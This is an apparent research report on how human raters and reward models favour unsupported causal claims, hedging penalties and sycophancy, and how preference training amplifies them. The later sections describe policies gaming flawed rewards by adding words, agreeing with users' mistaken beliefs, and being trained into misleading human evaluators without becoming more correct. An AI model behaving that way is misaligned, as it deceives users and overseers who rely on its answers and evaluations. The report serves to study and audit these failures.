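When raters accept or reject single answers, the team can use signal detection theory, a standard method for separating discrimination from response bias. The hit rate H is the share of supported causal claims that raters accept, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of unsupported causal claims that they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

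d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, with 0 meaning none, and c measures response bias, with a positive value meaning a stricter standard. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas and sign convention for AI models that decide when to act.

In another invented example, raters accept 80 per cent of supported claims and 60 per cent of unsupported ones. The team warns a second group that correlation is not causation, and that group accepts 65 and 45 per cent respectively.

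| | Accept supported claims | Accept unsupported claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Warning | 65% | 45% | 0.51 | −0.13 |

The warning made raters stricter but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. It prevented a quarter of the errors on unsupported claims, but raters also rejected 15 per cent more of the supported claims. With equal numbers of both kinds, 60 per cent of judgements were correct both before and after the warning. If the team had tested only unsupported claims, the warning would have looked like a success. The small drop in d′ is not evidence that the warning did harm, because with 326 judgements behind each percentage, the margin of error on that drop would be about 0.28 either way.

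Training can improve discrimination without reliably shifting bias. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested a session on telling AI-generated images from real ones. After training, d′, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.36, while c, which measures bias, shifted by a statistically unreliable 0.12 towards answering "AI". The session used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which could have taught the analysts just to answer "AI" more often. Whether training on causal claims would have the same effect is an open question, but d′ and c are the right measures for testing it.

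*Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts it as a hit when a person accepts correct AI advice and as a false alarm when they accept incorrect advice. It includes only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's, so that people who already agreed are not counted as persuaded. A team could do the same by asking raters for their own conclusion before showing them the answer. The drawback is that raters would then have studied the data, which they may not do in their ordinary work.

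Any bonus for correct judgements should be the same for accepting a sound claim as for rejecting an unsound one, because uneven rewards can change response bias. In *The Psychophysics of Contingency Assessment*, Allan, Hannah and colleagues (2008) varied which correct judgement earned more points. Three of their five participants greatly changed their standard for responding, but their d′, which measures how well they could tell the cases apart, hardly changed.

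The recovery rate should be the same in both evidence versions, because frequent outcomes also make people more likely to report a cause.

With only ten claims of each kind, some raters will accept all or none of them, and z is infinite at 100 and 0 per cent. A common correction is to count ten out of ten as 9.5 and none as 0.5. It is better to analyse all judgements together in one model, as Sultan and colleagues did with a probit regression that allows for differences between people and between headlines.

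### How many judgements the test needs

To detect a difference between 75 and 65 per cent, the team needs about 326 independent judgements with each kind of evidence. The usual formula for two percentages is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With these percentages, n = 7.85 × 0.415/0.01, or about 326. Even then, the estimate of discrimination would be rough, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.14 to 0.82.

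The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the question. If raters really choose the unsupported claim 65 per cent of the time, about 85 independent judgements are enough to show that this is more than half. Detecting a difference between 70 and 65 per cent would take about 1,370 judgements with each kind of evidence. The question-answering study had 50 people in each group, a reasonable number for detecting medium-sized effects on rating scales. But with 50 independent choices per condition, a team would detect a difference between 75 and 65 per cent only about a fifth of the time.

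Repeated judgements from the same rater are not independent, because someone who likes causal answers in one pair will probably like them in the next. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the required number. For m judgements per rater with a correlation of ρ between them, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each rater makes 20 judgements and the correlation between judgements by the same rater is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The team then needs about 636 judgements with each kind of evidence, or 64 raters in all.

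The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a pilot should check. If most raters always made the same kind of choice, as in the mixed group described earlier, the correlation would be close to 1, and 20 judgements from one person would give little more information than one. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* used a single quiz question with over 22,000 students, so repeated judgements were not a concern.

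The formula assumes that each rater sees only one kind of evidence. In the design where each rater judges ten scenarios of each kind, a rater's general liking for causes affects both percentages and largely cancels out of the difference, so 64 raters should be more than enough for the main comparison. Variation in how strongly raters respond to the evidence does not cancel. The response may also vary by scenario. If the evidence sentence has an effect in some scenarios but not in others, the team needs more scenarios, and hiring more raters will not help.

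Comparing two groups takes even more judgements. Suppose a warning widens the gap between supported and unsupported claims from 10 to 20 points, for example by lowering the unsupported share from 65 to 55 per cent. Detecting that change would take about 670 independent judgements in each of four conditions, roughly four times the total for the main comparison. A team with a small budget should settle the main question before it tests remedies.

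### How the test can mislead

Raters may read the correlational answer as a causal one. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave people sentences with invented names, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", and asked which thing was more likely to cause the other. Between 82 and 94 per cent chose the first, depending on the wording. In a later study, people could also answer that a third factor was responsible, but 47 per cent chose a direct cause even when the sentence said only "is associated with".

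A rater who prefers "the pill is associated with a higher chance of recovery" may therefore be rewarding a causal claim. Counts of patients, as in the example above, should be less likely to be read as causal, though nobody seems to have tested this wording. The team can test it by showing each answer to a separate group of readers and asking whether it says that the pill caused the recoveries. If readers respond the same way to both answers, the raters' choices between them are little help in measuring whether raters reward causal claims.

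Some raters choose the correlational answer for a bad reason. *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology* describes students who conclude that a correlational study rules out a cause. Raters who reason this way would get full marks on the observational pairs. To find them, the team can ask at the end whether the pill could have raised the recovery rate when patients decided for themselves whether to take it. The right answer is that it could have, but the data do not establish that it did.

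Exclusion rules can remove people whose errors the test should measure. The attention checks in *Causal Support* were data sets with an especially clear answer, and the researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave too little weight to the right explanation. In the first experiment that rule would have excluded 48 per cent of participants, so they relaxed it and excluded 26 per cent. Someone who fails such a check may be careless or may be bad at causal reasoning. A safer check would test attention without requiring causal reasoning, for example by showing raters a pair of answers in which one misreports a number from the table. The team should also report the results with and without exclusions.

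Keeping careless raters also distorts the results. If 26 per cent of raters chose at random, an overall result of 75 and 65 per cent would mean 84 and 70 per cent among the rest. Discrimination among the attentive raters would be 0.78, well above the 0.48 that the team measured, but their tendency to choose the unsupported claim would also be higher.

The team can detect many other problems in the data if it plans for them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in a later session, wording equivalent items differently and randomising their order, since a real preference should stay the same in all three cases.

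| Problem | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Raters overlook the evidence sentence. | At the end, many cannot say how patients came to take the pill. |
| Raters guess the purpose. | They respond to evidence much more strongly in the last pairs than in the first few. |
| Raters favour one side of the screen. | Their choices change when the answers swap places. |
| Raters have no stable preference. | They choose differently when the same pair returns a week later. |
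| Raters respond to a particular phrase. | The result disappears when the team rewrites both answers with the same meaning. |
| Raters let a chatbot do the work. | They finish implausibly fast, and their written reasons resemble one another. |

The invented answers are also shorter and tidier than most real ones. A model's answer about a clinic might run to five paragraphs, name a confounder in the second and recommend the pill in the last. Raters who do well on three-sentence answers could miss that the confounder undermines the recommendation. A team that already has preference data can check this by taking a few hundred real pairs in which only one answer makes an unsupported causal claim and counting how often that answer won. The answers in those pairs will differ in many other ways, so the count cannot show why raters chose them. But if the unsupported answer wins far more often in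 the real pairs than in the controlled test, the short answers have probably made the raters look better than they are.

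## How raters' errors enter the reward model

Developers train a reward model on raters' choices, without an answer key, so it can learn anything that helps predict those choices, including raters' mistakes. It may score an unsupported causal claim highly because most raters made the same error about it. It may also do so when no rater erred, if causal claims happen to be worded like the good answers in the rest of the data. No published audit appears to have tested reward models on unsupported causal claims, so the evidence that raters' errors enter the reward model comes from studies of confident and doubtful wording.

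### Random mistakes and a shared bias

Suppose that careful raters choose the unsupported answer about the clinic's pill 30 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its score is then 0.85 points below the cautious answer's. Now let a fraction q of all judgements come out reversed at random, because raters click on the wrong answer or lose track of which is which. The unsupported answer's share of the choices becomes

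q + (1 − 2q) × 0.30

With q at 0.2, the wrong answer's share rises from 0.30 to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38. It still loses, as it does for any q below one half.

If raters instead share a bias towards causal answers of 1.25 in log-odds, their odds of choosing one are about 3.5 times as high. The log-odds for the unsupported answer rise from −0.85 to 0.40, so raters choose it 60 per cent of the time.

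| Raters | Choose the unsupported answer | Its score minus the cautious answer's | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30% | −0.85 | 58% |
| Careful, with random reversals | 38% | −0.49 | 53% |
| Careful, with a shared bias | 60% | +0.40 | 52% |

More ratings help against random reversals. With 100 ratings of the pair, the wrong answer would win a majority by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Under the shared bias, more ratings make the estimate more precise but leave the order wrong. The wrong answer's share is 60 per cent, give or take 10 points, with 100 ratings, and 60 per cent, give or take one point, with 10,000. Checking how often two raters agree, a common quality check, would not reveal the problem either, because agreement is almost the same in the last two rows.

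A biased minority of raters can be enough to make the unsupported causal answer the majority choice. If 30 per cent of raters always choose that answer, and the remaining careful raters choose it 30 per cent of the time, it receives 51 per cent of the choices. If the same minority choose at random instead, it receives 36 per cent.

Few pairs in a real dataset get 100 ratings, and many get only one. The reward model instead averages across pairs by giving similar scores to similar answers. Random errors on questions about pills, sales methods and city policies then largely cancel out, while a preference for causal answers across all these questions accumulates.

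A more complex statistical model of the raters would not remove the shared bias by itself. Adding a reliability parameter for each rater can reduce the influence of careless raters, but the model still counts whatever the reliable raters agree on as quality. A developer could add a term for a general liking of causal answers. But if all the choices come from pairs like the clinic's, the developer cannot tell how much of the 0.40 is bias and how much is a real difference in quality. Separating the two requires outside information, such as an answer key or pairs in which the causal answer is known to be right.

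In one dataset, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than more consistent raters did. Symmetric noise would have left the two averages about equal, so the result counts against the view that errors average out at scale. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss that view, along with the view that richer noise models can absorb the errors. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company could not have used them to screen those raters out in advance. These ratings were about harm, and nobody has measured how large a shared lean towards causal claims is. The shift of 1.25 is therefore an illustration, but if careful raters choose the unsupported causal answer 30 per cent of the time, any shift above 0.85 would reverse the order.

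### When wording stands in for quality

The reward model can misjudge answers about the clinic's records even if raters make no mistakes about causes, or if the training data contain no unsupported causal claims. This can happen if confident wording usually accompanies good answers elsewhere in the training data.

Language models' hedged answers are often less accurate than their confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions and asked them to express their certainty. Emphatic answers, such as those with "I'm certain", were right 53 per cent of the time, and hedged answers 32 per cent. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a similar gap when models were not asked to state their confidence: hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent.

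If one hedged and one unhedged answer are drawn at random from the later results and exactly one is right, it is the unhedged one about 73 per cent of the time. The same calculation on the earlier figures gives 71 per cent for emphatic against hedged answers. Raters compare answers to the same question, and hedges probably cluster on hard questions, so the true share may be lower. Even so, a rater who always picked the correct answer would pick the more confident one most of the time.

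A reward model that can't fully check an answer can predict better by also using this clue. Suppose that wording alone identifies the better answer in 70 per cent of training pairs (log-odds of 0.85), and that the model's check of whether the evidence supports a claim is right 60 per cent of the time (0.41). If the two clues are independent, the more accurate one determines the best prediction when they disagree. So when the wording favours the causal answer and the check favours the cautious one, the causal answer has a 61 per cent chance of being better. If the check were right 80 per cent of the time, that chance would be 37 per cent, and the model should predict the cautious answer.

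This is especially bad for answers that are cautious about causation. "Taking the pill raised the recovery rate" sounds like a correct answer about a capital city, while "these records cannot show whether the pill helped" sounds like an answer from a model that doesn't know. It is also harder to check which of the two the evidence supports than to check the name of a capital.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates the mechanism in a simulation. Human preference depends only on an answer's content, but a hidden common cause both improves content and increases length. The reward model receives a noisy measure of content and an exact measure of length. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero, because length helps predict the part of content that the noisy measure misses. A policy could then raise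 its reward by adding words. The result would be the same if the simulation used confident wording instead of length.

More data of the same kind may not help either. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the number of preference judgements in robot tasks from 200 to 2,000. The standard methods improved only slightly before levelling off. The paper attributes this to the extra data reinforcing the methods' reliance on misleading features.

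In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for features of answers that predict which one people choose. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left. Raters probably rejected these answers because the users had asked about something else. Their choices were sensible, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. A reward model may also learn to penalise hedges if raters mostly see them in answers that don't need them.

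Finding a clue in the training data does not prove that a model uses it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that an AI judge can learn to rely on a feature even if that feature does not cause people's preferences. A model may also ignore a feature that would have helped it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested which clues were used by two language models trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. They removed a suspected clue with a minimal edit and measured how much the model's prediction changed. One combination of words raised the odds of a particular label tenfold in the training data, yet neither model depended on it. Three other clues affected one model but had almost no effect on the other.

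Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, and found that its labels correlate with surface features. For example, mathematics answers with a teacherly opening were more likely to be labeled as preferred. They did not test any reward model on those features, so it is an open question whether reward models exploit them.

### What raters do with confidence and doubt

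Early studies of preference data differed on whether raters like confidence or only dislike doubt. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI answers were and found that people preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors. This second finding is more relevant here, because a rater asked only to find mistakes should ignore tone.

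Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in the four datasets behind an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02 per cent of those they rejected. Emphatic wording was also slightly rarer in chosen texts, at 2.72 per cent against 2.95 per cent. So annotators disfavoured hedges but did not favour emphatic wording. This does not directly conflict with the other study, which deliberately changed the tone of answers. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in existing texts, where an emphatic phrase may come with other faults.

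The datasets showed a small bias against hedges. If they hold as many chosen as rejected texts, texts with a hedge were chosen 47 per cent of the time. The reward model trained on these data penalized hedges far more heavily. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", and compared the average scores.

| Opening of the answer | Average reward score |
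|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.89 points corresponds to a 99.7 per cent probability that raters prefer the plain opening to the hedged one. That figure exaggerates the gap, because the openings contained no answer, so the reward model could score only their wording, and its training data probably included few such fragments. But the model ranked plain statements first, as the raters did.

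Zhou and colleagues' results are dated, because both the models they tested and the practice of training on those four datasets are from 2023. Movva and colleagues provide later evidence from a wider range of data. They estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
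| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says that the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | No reliable change |
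| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF is the closest thing in these data to a penalty on causal caution, because a cautious answer also declines to give the verdict the user asked for. Movva and colleagues warn that a model may learn from it to avoid all uncertainty, when it should learn to help where it can. But the feature includes both a well-reasoned "the data cannot show this" and plain evasion, and raters may have penalized only the evasion.

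In PRISM, by contrast, participants marked down firm opinions as well as refusals to engage. They had been encouraged to raise contested subjects such as abortion and religion. Raters' preference for confidence therefore depends on the subject, and a reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets may learn preferences that match none of them. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results do not cover cases like the clinic's, where the evidence determines which answer is better.

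*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how hedges affect people's judgement of statements that are either right or wrong. When hedges appeared only on an AI partner's wrong statements, people accepted 34 per cent of them, down from 59 per cent. But when the AI system placed its own hedges, it also hedged some correct statements. People's ratings of how likely those statements were to be correct fell from 82 to 59 out of 100, while ratings of hedged wrong statements fell only from 62 to 52. People took the hedge as a sign of error even when the statement was correct. A rater who reads "the records cannot show this" in the same way would give a careful answer a lower rating.

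### What audits of reward models have found

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models, most of them near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking, score answers that express doubt. They used questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. In their view, a reward model that is competent at a task should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one.

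All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The penalty for hedging was also large enough to reduce their accuracy, which fell by 22.6 per cent on average when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. In the pairs that account for this drop, the penalty exceeded any scoring advantage the correct answer had for being correct. The first result alone could not show the penalty's size, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so even a tiny penalty would decide every pair that differs only in a hedge.

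Fein and colleagues also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, to test whether the reward models rewarded high confidence mainly on questions they could answer. The correlation between rewarding confidence and being right was weak at best, ranging from about zero in the OpenAssistant model, which Zhou and colleagues had probed, to 0.35 in the model where it was strongest.

How a reward model scores length also matters, because a cautious answer has to explain what is missing and is usually longer than a bare causal claim. The older OpenAssistant model scored wordy answers higher. The developers of several newer models tried to remove that bias but overcorrected, and those models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Such a model could score a careful paragraph about who chose to take the pill below one confident sentence just because the paragraph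 is longer.

The audit also measured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right without a suggested answer, then added one to the user's message.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong | Sides with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | over 99% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
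| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

People who ask whether a pill works have often taken it and hope that it does. If they say so, a reward model with these biases may give a higher score to an answer that agrees with them, regardless of any bias toward causal claims. However, three of the five models come from the same developer and share a training procedure, so the five results are not fully independent.

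None of this is direct evidence about causal claims. A penalty on hedging shows that a reward model can penalize expressions of doubt, but causal caution involves more than expressing doubt. In the clinic example, the prefix that Fein and colleagues used would produce "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the pill raised the recovery rate", which is an unsupported causal claim with a vague hedge. Penalizing that sentence would do no harm if the cautious answer scored higher. The cautious answer, "these records cannot show whether the pill helped, because patients chose for themselves", states without doubt that the data cannot settle the question. A reward model might penalize it as a hedge or reward it as a firm, specific statement. Fein and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked mostly with tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and they did not train a policy.

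There is also evidence that reward models do not simply reward boldness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Vague answers were defined as those that make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models favoured vague answers much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness.

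A vague answer can still be incautious. Their example of one, that exercise "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being", makes four causal claims. The specific version names a mechanism and would be easier to refute. A reward model that favors vague answers might well prefer "the pill supports recovery" to a detailed account of why the records cannot show that it does.

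Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models' preferences differ from people's. The five features they studied had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of one strong reward model. In the training data, annotators favoured some of these features only slightly. When only one of two answers contained jargon, for instance, they chose that answer 54.4 per cent of the time.

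Part of this amplification comes from how choices are counted. A preference of 54.4 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.18 points, and a lead of any size makes a reward model choose the jargon every time when the answers are otherwise equal. Counting cannot explain the change of sign, however. Also, the people who judged the test pairs were not the annotators of the training data, and the isolated feature was easier to notice. With those reservations, the result means that testing raters can't replace testing the reward model, because raters who pass may still produce data from which a reward model learns to prefer causal wording.

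A more basic objection is that many recorded choices express no settled preference for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, they attributed 57 per cent to the rater having no real opinion and 32 per cent to opinions made up on the spot. For prompts that had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

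If choices about causal answers are equally unstable, it would be wrong to say that raters value unsupported causes. A different wording of the question might produce different choices, which matters for finding a remedy. But instability protects the reward model only if the unstable choices are evenly split. The record is the same whether a rater is convinced that the pill works or has no opinion and picks whichever answer sounds surer.

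### Whether AI judges share the error

AI models increasingly replace human raters, and they also seem to penalize hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven language models score pairs of job-interview answers with much the same content, one hedged and one confident. All seven scored the hedged answers lower, by between 0.41 and 1.30 points. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama had the largest gap, more than twice that of the 8-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not reduce the bias in this comparison. An interviewer may reasonably value confidence, but a reader of clinic records should not.

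Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges were more biased than people towards answers that agree with the user. Three leading commercial models of early 2025 chose the more flattering and agreeable answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Current models may behave differently.

It is less clear whether AI judges make the same causal error, and some may make the opposite one. The model in Chang's tests that rejected most valid causal claims would, if used as a judge, push a policy towards refusing causal questions altogether. A developer can't infer how a judge treats causal claims from how it treats hedging.

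A model judge's bias acts like a bias shared by a whole group of human raters, because the same model gives every verdict. Using several judges helps only if their errors differ, and in the interview study all seven were biased in the same direction.

### An audit that would test causal claims directly

The direct test changes only the study design and keeps the wording of the answers fixed. An auditor can reuse the pairs built for the raters, which give two versions of each scenario: one where a random draw decided who took the pill, and one where the patients decided. The reward model scores the causal answer and the correlational answer under both versions, giving four scores per scenario.

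Let L_trial be the causal answer's lead over the correlational one, measured as the difference in their reward scores, when the pill was assigned at random, and let L_choice be its lead when patients chose. As in the test of raters, the difference between the two leads measures discrimination and their average measures response bias. A difference in reward scores is a log-odds in the Bradley–Terry formula, so these numbers are on the same scale as the raters' results. The leads below are invented.

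| Reward model | L_trial | L_choice | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the study design | 1.50 | −1.50 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Rewards causal wording | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Rewards cautious wording | −1.10 | −1.20 | 0.10 | −1.15 |
| Copies raters who choose the causal answer in 75% and 65% of pairs | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.86 |

There is some reason to expect low discrimination. Movva and colleagues tried to predict people's choices from numerical summaries of the answers' text, and adding the user's prompt did not improve the predictions. They suggest that answers often repeat the prompt's important details. If so, a reward model can do well on ordinary data while making little use of the prompt, which is the only part this audit changes.

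The audit needs a control sentence that uses the phrase "random draw" without describing who took the pill, such as "A random draw decided which patients got a morning appointment." If the causal answer's lead rises as much after this sentence as after the real one, the reward model is reacting to the phrase and not to the design. The auditor can also describe the real design without the phrase, for example as a coin toss for each patient, and check whether the lead still rises. Scoring the same text twice adds no information, so the auditor needs many scenarios. If discrimination varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 scenarios estimate its average with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

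Changing a feature in a realistic answer of several paragraphs requires rewriting, which is riskier because it changes more than the intended feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues add a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, then check that the scores move as expected. Only 35 to 38 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations of three reward models' preferences passed both checks. A plausible explanation of why a reward model scored an answer highly is therefore weak evidence until someone has edited the answer and scored it again.

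Auditing the reward model on the same pairs used to test raters would help locate the error. If raters respond to the study design and the reward model does not, the fault probably lies in how the reward model learned from their choices. If neither responds to it, the reward model may have learned the error from the raters' choices on pairs like these, or it may have learned to reward causal wording from unrelated pairs.

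Training new reward models can separate these explanations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a suitable design for two other qualities, truthfulness and instruction-following. It uses four training sets in which the correlation between the two varies, then tests each reward model on pairs where one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. For causal claims, a team would vary the correlation between confident causal wording and the better answer, while keeping every label correct. If the reward models favour unsupported claims more as that correlation rises, the correlation is enough to cause the problem without any rater errors. The team could then replace the correct labels with the raters' actual choices and measure how much their errors add.

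## What optimising a flawed reward does to a model's answers

A reward model that scores unsupported causal claims above cautious answers does no harm until someone uses it to train a policy. No published study appears to have counted such claims in a model's answers before and after preference-based training. The evidence on how the reward model affects the policy therefore comes from a formula and from experiments on other kinds of unfounded answer.

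### How a small preference grows

Most papers write β for the strength of the penalty on moving away from the starting model, which the earlier formula called τ. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the trained policy's probability, and both averages run over the trained policy's answers. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help. That requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

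π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. So training weights each answer by exp(r/β).

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer the unsupported causal answer to the cautious one, perhaps because they share a bias towards causes. A reward model that learns this preference exactly scores the causal answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points. If the starting model makes the unsupported claim 20 per cent of the time, the odds of the claim are 0.25. With β at 1, training multiplies these odds by 1.5, and the share of answers that make the claim rises to about 27 per cent. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the share rises to about 94 per cent.

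| Share before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 7% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

Forty per cent of raters preferred the cautious answer, yet in the last column of the middle row the policy gives it about 6 per cent of the time. Raising the other answer's share from 20 to 94 per cent increases the average reward by only 0.30 points. The penalty is β times the average log ratio, which grows by 1.28. The increase in the penalty is therefore about four times the increase in reward when β is 1, and less than half of it when β is 0.1.

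The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The example assumes that all causal answers share one score and all cautious answers share another, that the reward model has learned the raters' odds perfectly, and that training reaches the maximum. Real training often stops well short of that maximum. Developers also add other rewards, such as tests of whether a program runs, and these may favour careful reasoning.

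The result also depends on the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed the same weighting for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that the change in how often a behaviour occurs is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its share before training. If a model almost never credits the pill when the records show no effect, training amplifies the error little, as the top row shows, unless the penalty is very weak.

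Scores vary among answers of the same kind, and this can reverse the effect. The average reward of each kind of answer decides the direction under weak optimisation, but Shapira and colleagues show that a few answers with very high rewards can decide it under strong optimisation. Suppose 99 per cent of unsupported causal answers score half a point below the cautious ones, while 1 per cent are so well written that they score a point above. Weak optimisation, with β at 1, lowers the share of unsupported claims from 20 to 14 per cent. Strong optimisation, with β at 0.1, raises it to 98 per cent, and nearly all of these claims come from the well-written answers. A developer who checked the policy only after weak optimisation would wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

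Some developers skip the training and use the reward model to pick the best of N sampled answers. If every causal answer outscores every cautious one, by any margin, the share of causal answers rises from the policy's 20 per cent to 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59 per cent with four samples and 97 per cent with 16.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect by adding a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the highest-scoring of N answers was selected, agreement became more common on those prompts as N grew, and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore makes whichever kind of answer scores higher more common, so it should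 reduce unsupported causal claims on questions where the better-supported answer scores higher.

### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on whether this kind of training misleads people, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem.

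The reading model's reward came from either a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments or the reward model trained on ChatbotArena votes. There were too few human ratings for programming, so the researchers simulated them. In a pilot, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

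People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The reading task had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. The programming task had 10 students with Python experience, who could run the code and had ten minutes per question. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, and the researchers calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

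| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Each false positive rate seems to rest on roughly 100 answers, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the rises in these rates are larger than that. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rises don't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators didn't try less hard either, since they used the full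 three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and false positives rose much less.

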